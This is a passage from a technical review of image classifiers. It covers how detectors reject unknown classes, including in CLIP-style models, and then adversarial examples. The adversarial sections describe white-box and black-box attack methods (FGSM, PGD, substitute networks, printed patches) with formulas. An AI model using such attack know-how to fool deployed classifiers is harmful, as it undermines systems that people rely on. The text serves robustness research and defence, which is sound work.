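where $N_{\text{test}}$ includes both known and unknown classes. With 1,000 known classes, going from 1,000 unknown classes to 10,000 raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59. Vaze and colleagues tried this with randomly chosen classes, and detection got worse by only about 0.6%. Switching from easy to hard classes cost 5 to 6%.

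Close relatives are hard to reject partly because they share visible parts with a known class. An unlisted shark has the fins and body shape that raise the logits for listed sharks. Training also doesn't push a network to learn features beyond those it needs to separate its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because features that separate cats from trucks don't have to separate cats from dogs. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

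Images far from the known classes also differ from them in more layers of the network. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activations in successive layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Images from unknown CIFAR-10 classes looked like known ones in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and began to differ only in later layers. Photographs of house numbers already differed in the early layers.

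### What the detectors measure

Detectors fall into three main families. One uses the softmax values or the logits, one uses distances between features, and one adds images from outside the known classes to the training data.

Confidence belongs to the first family, and so does the largest logit, which Vaze and colleagues recommend for open-set recognition:

$$S(x) = \max_j v_j(x)$$

The toy classifier from earlier gave the same confidence, 0.844, for the logits 4, 2 and 1 as for 0, −2 and −3. The largest logit is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it keeps information that softmax discards. This information is useful because unfamiliar images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude. Dhamija and colleagues saw this with the Devanagari characters, and Wang and colleagues saw it with photographs. The energy score, $\log \sum_j e^{v_j(x)}$, also preserves magnitude, but it uses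 all the logits.

The second family looks at the features before the last layer turns them into logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$S(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the image's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for more where the training images agree. If the features vary independently, a feature that is 2 units from its average adds 1 to the distance when its variance is 4, but 16 when its variance is 0.25.

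The third family includes outlier exposure, which trains the network on known classes and outside pictures at once by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the network when its softmax values for an outside picture $x'$ differ from $u$, which gives every known class the same probability (one third each if there are three). This method doesn't add an "other" class to the list of classes, so the user still rejects an image when its confidence or largest logit is low.

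Wang and colleagues compared detectors from the first and third families on small and large benchmarks. The AUROC scores below are for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six other datasets, and for larger networks tested on Vaze and colleagues' easy and hard unknown classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against six other datasets | ImageNet, easy / hard | Birds, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
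| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Largest logit | 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Energy | 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| Outlier exposure with 300,000 images | 0.99 | – | – |
| Outlier exposure with photographs of places | – | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Outlier exposure with general photographs (YFCC15M) | – | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.70 |

Outlier exposure nearly solves the problem on the small benchmark, but on the large ones it helps a little or does harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the small-scale success largely to the outside pictures used in training, which had features similar to those of the test pictures. For ImageNet, it is hard to find outside pictures that cover everything a user might submit. Outlier exposure can also damage the classifier. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy on altered or restyled pictures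 of the known classes fell by over 10%.

Confidence, largest logit and energy perform almost equally well in this table, and an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 leaves many errors. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with scores of this kind. At the threshold that kept 95% of images from known classes, the models accepted on average over 60% of images from unknown classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-O, a deliberately harder test, together with ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues describe it as samples of classes held out from the larger ImageNet, which have no label in the standard list. Hendrycks and colleagues kept images to which ResNet-50 had given a known label with high confidence. A low score therefore shows that a detector shares ResNet-50's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would fail on unknown objects in general.

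### Is a better classifier also better at rejecting?

Vaze and colleagues argue that much of the progress in open-set recognition came from better classifiers rather than better detectors. They trained networks on some classes of several small datasets and tested them on the rest. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones was 0.95. On ImageNet, the correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for hard unknown classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

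Longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques raised the ordinary confidence baseline's average AUROC over six benchmarks from 0.79 to 0.93. Replacing confidence with the largest logit raised it to 0.95, about level with the best specialised methods. Nearly nine tenths of the total gain therefore came from training a better classifier.

Their theoretical explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated. If low confidence is also a sign of a new class, they should be better at detecting new classes too. Calibration doesn't establish that link, because it concerns only images of known classes.

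Wang and colleagues confirm the positive relationship for small datasets, but report that on large ones, more accurate classifiers did worse at out-of-distribution detection. The disagreement may arise partly because Vaze and colleagues tested only new classes, while the large-scale tests by Wang and colleagues also include blurred photographs and drawings of known classes. A better classifier should treat a sketch of a hammerhead much like a photograph of one, which makes the sketch harder to flag as unusual.

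An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They retrained their CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the largest logit on the six other datasets fell from 0.94 to 0.87. On the four benchmarks with held-out classes, it rose from 0.90 to 0.91. So a gain in accuracy can come with much worse detection of images in a different style, even if detection of new classes stays about the same.

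The evidence favours Vaze and colleagues' view that improving a classifier usually helps it reject images of new classes. But accuracy alone isn't a safe basis for choosing a network for this task. A vision transformer in their ImageNet comparison did better at rejection than its accuracy predicted, and its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen classes. Many current networks start from similarly broad training, so they can already have been trained on classes that are missing from the classifier's list.

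### Do the detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues reject the idea of detecting new classes with a classifier trained only on known ones. They argue that low confidence indicates uncertainty about which known label fits, and a large distance indicates unusual features, but that neither is evidence that the image comes from a new class. A classifier that separates cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

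Detectors can confuse known and unknown classes in either direction. Many ImageNet photographs, like the one with an agama and a jeep, show objects from several known classes, so the classifier is reasonably unsure about them. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on logits separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same range of confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

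To test distance-based detectors, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of known and unknown images. No real detector has this advantage, because the unknown images aren't available in advance. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. This shows that no straight border separates them, but a curved one might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. The standard detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, which shows that they are not using all the information they have.

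Much of this gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular set of unknown images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing in advance which unknown objects would appear.

Li and colleagues also consider several remedies:

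- **Combining logits with distances** helped on some datasets but not consistently.
- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models** works less well as training data grow. With unlimited pictures of known classes, all the models would agree, though unknown classes would still exist.
- **Larger models trained on more data** did better. Even a very large network trained on internet-scale data had over 5% error that the linear test attributed to overlapping features.
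- **Modelling how likely each image is** under the training distribution doesn't settle whether another source is more likely.

They illustrate the last point with numbers on a line. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is much more likely to be unknown. Ranking inputs by this model gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92, the best possible score for these two curves.

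An indirect sign can still be useful despite this critique, and AUROC scores of 0.75 to 0.95 are well above guessing. Vaze and colleagues' results suggest that the sign gets more reliable as classifiers improve. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps, but deny that it removes the underlying mismatch.

Another reply concerns what would count as the right question. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the ratio

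$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x)}$$

and the numerator depends on what unknown images look like. Somebody has to assume this or collect examples, which brings back the limits of known unknowns. Every detector therefore needs some assumption about the unknown, and the critique is strongest against people who treat a detector's score as though it needed none.

A score may also fail because it doesn't suit a network's features, even if its basic idea is sound. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, give the Mahalanobis distance as an example. It worked on small datasets but was unstable on ImageNet until researchers rescaled the features. In their own ImageNet tests, the rescaled version was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, and the original in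 6%.

### No detector is best everywhere

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and vision transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. They varied the training method and used four sets of known classes. They grouped the unknown datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's features, so a dataset's group could change with the known classes. House numbers were in the middle group for CIFAR-10 but in the far group for TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

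Researchers ranked detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve and a related measure rather than AUROC, and looked for groups of leading detectors that did not differ statistically significantly.

| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | Scores based on softmax | Scores based on softmax |
| Near unknowns | Energy, largest logit | No consistent leader |
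| Middle unknowns | Mostly scores based on the geometry of features | Mostly a score for how badly a few main patterns reconstruct the features |
| Far unknowns | Scores based on the geometry of features | Often scores based on what the main patterns leave out |

The top row agrees with Shin and Kim's finding that plain confidence is hard to beat at catching ordinary errors. The other rows show why the best detector on one benchmark may not be the best on another. People who deploy a classifier seldom know in advance how far the unknown images will be from the known classes.

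Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict, without using any unknown images, which detectors would work well. They took eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the weights of the last layer. A simple model trained on one convolutional design used these measurements to shortlist detectors for another. They scored each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22. The average shortfall was 55% smaller than for the best single fixed detector on near unknowns, 75% smaller on middle ones and 80% smaller on far ones.

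The comparison favours the shortlist because it contained about eight detectors, and so had about eight chances to include a good one. For near, middle and far unknowns, the average shortfalls were 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57 for the fixed detector, 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43 for random shortlists of the same size, and 0.93, 0.88 and 0.50 for the predicted shortlist. The measurements therefore help, but on near and middle unknowns more than half of the improvement comes from having several candidates. The user must still choose one detector from the shortlist. The method also didn't carry over to vision transformers or to a set of 47 ImageNet models, where random shortlists did about as well.

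### Models that accept any list of names

CLIP and similar models seem to avoid the problem, because their training covers a huge range of objects and the user can name any class. But the user's list is still closed, as Miller and colleagues point out. The model compares the image's list of numbers, $e^I$, with a similar list $e^q_j$ for each of the $N$ names, and returns the closest match:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \text{sim}(e^I, e^q_j)$$

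If the user asks CLIP to choose between "great white shark" and "scuba diver", it cannot answer "hammerhead", even if it would recognise one when given the name. The user can fix this by adding the missing name, which is easier than retraining an ordinary classifier, but they have to know what is missing.

Miller and colleagues tested six models with the correct name removed from the list, and all six had trouble. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46 to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with the best score for each model. When they raised the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct, the models kept at most 11% of their correct answers. The test is demanding because the correct name is missing in half the trials and close relatives of the missing class often remain on the list.

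Raw similarity was a worse indicator of an unknown class than softmax confidence. For CLIP, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for confidence. In ordinary classifiers, the raw score often does slightly better because it preserves the magnitude of the features. The difference may arise because this test used cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude and compares only directions.

Giving the classifier a longer list of names, such as every noun in the dictionary, may not help it handle unknown objects. When Miller and colleagues added related categories to the ImageNet list, both ordinary accuracy and the detection of unknown objects got worse, because a longer list contains more wrong names that might fit an image best.

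They also added meaningless strings such as "braxl" and treated any image that best matched one as unknown. Without the strings, the model ImageBind misclassified all 50,000 images whose correct name was missing. With 2,500 strings, it misclassified 22,872, while CLIP still misclassified 35,092. ImageBind's accuracy with the full list of names fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some known objects also matched a meaningless string best. For some models, most images that matched a string already had low confidence scores, so a confidence threshold would have rejected many of them anyway.

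Models that locate objects as well as name them had the same weakness. Miller and colleagues tested seven on everyday scenes, again without giving them the names of the objects in each picture. Most already had a built-in entry for "background", yet they averaged between 20 and 300 false detections per image. ViLD, which had the best ordinary performance, was the worst of the seven at separating correct detections from these errors.

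## How can a barely visible change alter the answer?

AlexNet labelled the altered hammerhead "scuba diver", although a person sees no difference from the original photograph. Random changes that small rarely change the label. But the network's answer depends on more than a hundred thousand pixel values, and someone who chooses whether to raise or lower each one can make many tiny effects add up. Researchers agree on this but disagree about why training leaves networks so sensitive to such changes.

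### What counts as a slight change

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image that it labels correctly, and $\delta$ a list of changes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial image if a person would still assign it to the original class and

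$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the whole change, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. Researchers mostly use two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. If values run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, so a limit of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by up to two steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74.

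Neither norm directly measures how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, yet the photograph looks the same to a person. A change with a small norm probably leaves the true class unchanged, but many changes with a large norm also leave it unchanged and might fool a network.

An untargeted attack can satisfy the definition with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance, so that $f(x+\delta)=y_{\text{target}}$. Targeted attacks are harder because an attacker who wants a hammerhead classified as a baseball can't use other wrong labels that are easier to produce.

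### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would rise or fall if each colour value increased slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. If they include only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and gradually move it towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

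A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network, alter images until the substitute mislabels them, and submit those images to the real target. The target mislabels them too surprisingly often. Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that one altered image could fool networks with different designs or training photographs. Any explanation of adversarial images therefore has to cover why they transfer between networks as well as why a single network mislabels them.

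### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that barely visible changes can alter a deep network's answer because the network behaves too much like a linear function. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier discovery of the effect had led to speculation that the cause was highly irregular borders between classes.

Take a linear score $w^\top x$, which multiplies each of the $n$ colour values by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top\eta$. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker increases a value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and decreases it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. Every value then contributes a positive amount:

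$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ on each value stays the same however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with $n$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a limit of 2/255, the score can change by

$$\frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 11.8$$

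In the toy classifier from earlier, the hammerhead logit was 4 and the great white logit was 2. Suppose the linear score is the great white logit minus the hammerhead logit, so it starts at −2. A change of 11.8 raises it to 9.8, and the classifier labels the image "great white shark" with confidence above 0.999. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the same weights and limit give a change of only 0.06.

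Random noise has far less effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 2/255 at random, the typical change in the score is about 0.03, or 388 times smaller than the attacker's. (The ratio is the square root of $n$.)

The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, and a deep network isn't linear. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. One such component, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A logit may therefore behave much like a linear score for images close to a given photograph.

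### The fast gradient sign method

If the linear explanation is right, a single step in the direction of the gradient should fool a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss, which is high when the network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with label $y$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, but the attack keeps them fixed. It computes how the loss depends on the pixels and moves every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For an ImageNet photograph, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer.

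| Network | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout networks are another design built from linear pieces. The MNIST changes are clearly visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits. Averaging twelve networks didn't help much. An attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of the digits.

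The RBF network is different because its units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. It misclassified over half of the altered digits, but with almost no confidence, so a confidence threshold would have rejected them. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks, those that resisted the attack did badly even on their training data.

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that causes an error in one will cause errors in others. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, their wrong labels matched 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

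Later attacks take many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which most of the experiments below use, repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the limit $\varepsilon$ if a step has taken it outside. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it also works where the network is too curved for a single step.

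### A border that is too close

The formula $\varepsilon m n$ doesn't by itself show that larger images are more vulnerable. The score of an unaltered image is also a sum of $n$ terms, so it might grow with image size as fast as the attacker's change does, making the change no more dangerous. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument for this vulnerability unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models don't have adversarial examples.

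One proposed explanation is that real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and the border between two classes can be slanted so that it lies very close to this surface. Suppose that all hammerheads lie on the horizontal axis between 1 and 2, and all great whites between −2 and −1. A vertical border through 0 separates them and is at least 1 unit from every image. The slanted line $y = 0.1x$ also separates them, but it is only about 0.1 units from the hammerhead at (1, 0). Both borders give the same accuracy on real images. In this analysis, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights) reduces the problem, whereas weak regularisation lets the border tilt to fit chance patterns in the training data.

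Kindermans and Staats (2022) report results consistent with this explanation in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They used an artificial visual task where they knew the true border between classes. Adversarial errors were almost everywhere and often looked like obvious mistakes. When they allowed only alterations that kept the images realistic, the errors fell by 90%. Most of the remaining errors were near the true border, where a person would also find the images hard to classify.

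### Predictive patterns that people don't use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that the directions that fool a network are also useful for classifying new images, so slanted borders do not come only from accidents in the training data.

Their theory treats a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

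$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

If a feature's $y\,g(x)$ averages 0.5 but an attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 under attack. The feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using such a feature.

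To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on such pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

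With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. A harder version always paired each class with the same wrong one, such as labelling every altered dog a cat. A network that learned only the visible content would then call every real dog a cat and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

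Shared patterns would also explain transfer, in which adversarial images made for one network fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harder set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial images more often fooled the designs that learned more from this set.

They then tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures, using an adversarially trained network to produce versions that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on these versions produced a more robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy when attacks were limited to a change of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. But at 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while a network trained directly against attacks kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had returned during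 training on the pictures meant to exclude them.

### Quirks of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial images have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had made some that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such images, accuracy was 11.3% with random wrong labels and 7.8% with fixed wrong labels, about the same as guessing. They call these images adversarial bugs.

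To see how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an alteration uses patterns in the data, it should change the copies' average output too. They counted an alteration as having little effect if that output changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 were:

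| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy under attack | Successful alterations with little effect on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the smallest limit, most successful alterations exploit quirks of one network. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, nearly all of them also fool the copies. Alterations that exploit quirks are also easier to disrupt. After a random flip, crop, rotation and change of colour, 86% of the images designed to fool only one network were classified correctly again, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label.

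The count depends on copies of a network learning the same features. If one copy learned a real pattern that the others missed, an attack that used that pattern would look like a bug. Even so, the table makes it hard to argue either that adversarial images are all accidents or that they all reflect real patterns.

### The link to errors in random noise

Classifiers also misclassify pictures covered in random noise, which few people find mysterious. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that these mistakes imply that adversarial images exist much closer to the original picture.

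Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each colour value. If the border of the error region is flat, its distance from the original image is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this gives $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is much farther away, at $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. The noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions, and only a small part of it points towards the border. An attacker can go straight there and finds an error 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

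Real borders needn't be flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they estimated how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an altered image with this label at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024.

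A theorem supports part of the argument for error regions of any shape, not just those with a flat border. If a classifier has error rate $\mu$ in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A classifier can keep errors farther than this from typical noisy pictures only by making fewer of them. The theorem covers only noisy pictures, so the claim about clean photographs rests on the measurements.

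If errors in noise and adversarial errors are linked, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial changes, and that adversarial training reduced errors in noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen no such benefit from training with random noise on MNIST, where the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. Ford and colleagues also found that one MNIST network resisted small adversarial changes but did no better in noise. The link is therefore better supported for photographs than for digits.

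### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues look for a cause in how networks store information. ResNet-18 represents an image with 512 features, and its last layer computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from them. At most 512 directions in this feature space can be at right angles to one another, so some class directions must overlap. A change that raises one class's score therefore also affects others. Researchers use the term superposition for representing more concepts than there are dimensions.

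In a small artificial network that squeezed 30 classes into 10 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes alone. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of classes became more alike. Image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer also showed the predicted structure.

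Stevinson and colleagues think superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that features overlap about twice as much in ordinary networks as in robust ones. This comparison can't establish that less overlap makes a network robust, because adversarial training may change both overlap and robustness.

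Most of these explanations are compatible. A network could learn fragile but predictive patterns, store them in overlapping directions and respond almost linearly to each. Its errors would then transfer to other networks and occur roughly where the noise measurements predict. The main conflict is over whether overfitting or the training objective is at fault. At the usual attack sizes, the evidence favours the objective. If that is right, more data or stronger regularisation would not be enough, and training would have to penalise reliance on fragile patterns.

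### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training does this by changing what the network minimises:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of training pictures, updates the weights using the altered pictures with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch and the new weights. For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which reduces the score in favour of the correct class by $\varepsilon m n$. The classifier can limit this reduction by relying less on large numbers of small weights.

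Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to alter digits and gave ordinary and altered digits equal weight in training. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's remaining errors had an average confidence of 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of them.

A network trained against a weak attack can seem robust but fail against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the single-step method against AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger attacks. Accuracy under attack was 74.7% at a limit of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 8/255. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was still 84.9%, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. PGD is safer for training but takes more computation, because every update needs several extra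 passes through the network.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test because many published defences only appeared to work. The leaderboard's main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 entries with the best ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026.

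| Data and limit | Robust accuracy | The same network's accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Even with the most robust ImageNet network, an attacker can turn about a fifth of the correct answers into wrong ones with changes of at most 4/255. The newest entries are from 2024, so the records had stood for some time.

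The last column overstates how much accuracy robust networks lose, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs or more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts such a loss, since a robust network doesn't use patterns that help classify ordinary images. But robustness doesn't reduce accuracy in every task. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, adversarial training reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

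All four records come from the method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after adversarial training. It finds the average value of each feature over the training set and replaces any value close to that average with the average. Small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use them. On ImageNet, the method raised robust accuracy from 59.6% to 62.1% with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The gradient is zero inside the flattened range, which could also hinder attacks that follow gradients without removing the errors those attacks are meant to find. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including a black-box attack, and RobustBench also invites attacks designed for a particular defence.

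A robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. It also applies only to one norm and one limit on the size of the change. A high score doesn't mean that the network sorts images as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concluded after evaluating 21 robust ImageNet classifiers. Developers are now extending adversarial training to models that combine pictures and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it first for CLIP and then to teach LLaVA, a chat model, to follow instructions about images.

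### Patches, logos and words

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can drop the limit on how much each pixel changes and restrict the altered area instead. An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern that can look like anything. To make one, the attacker searches for a pattern that produces the wrong label across many photographs, positions and angles, so that it still works as a sticker in front of a camera.

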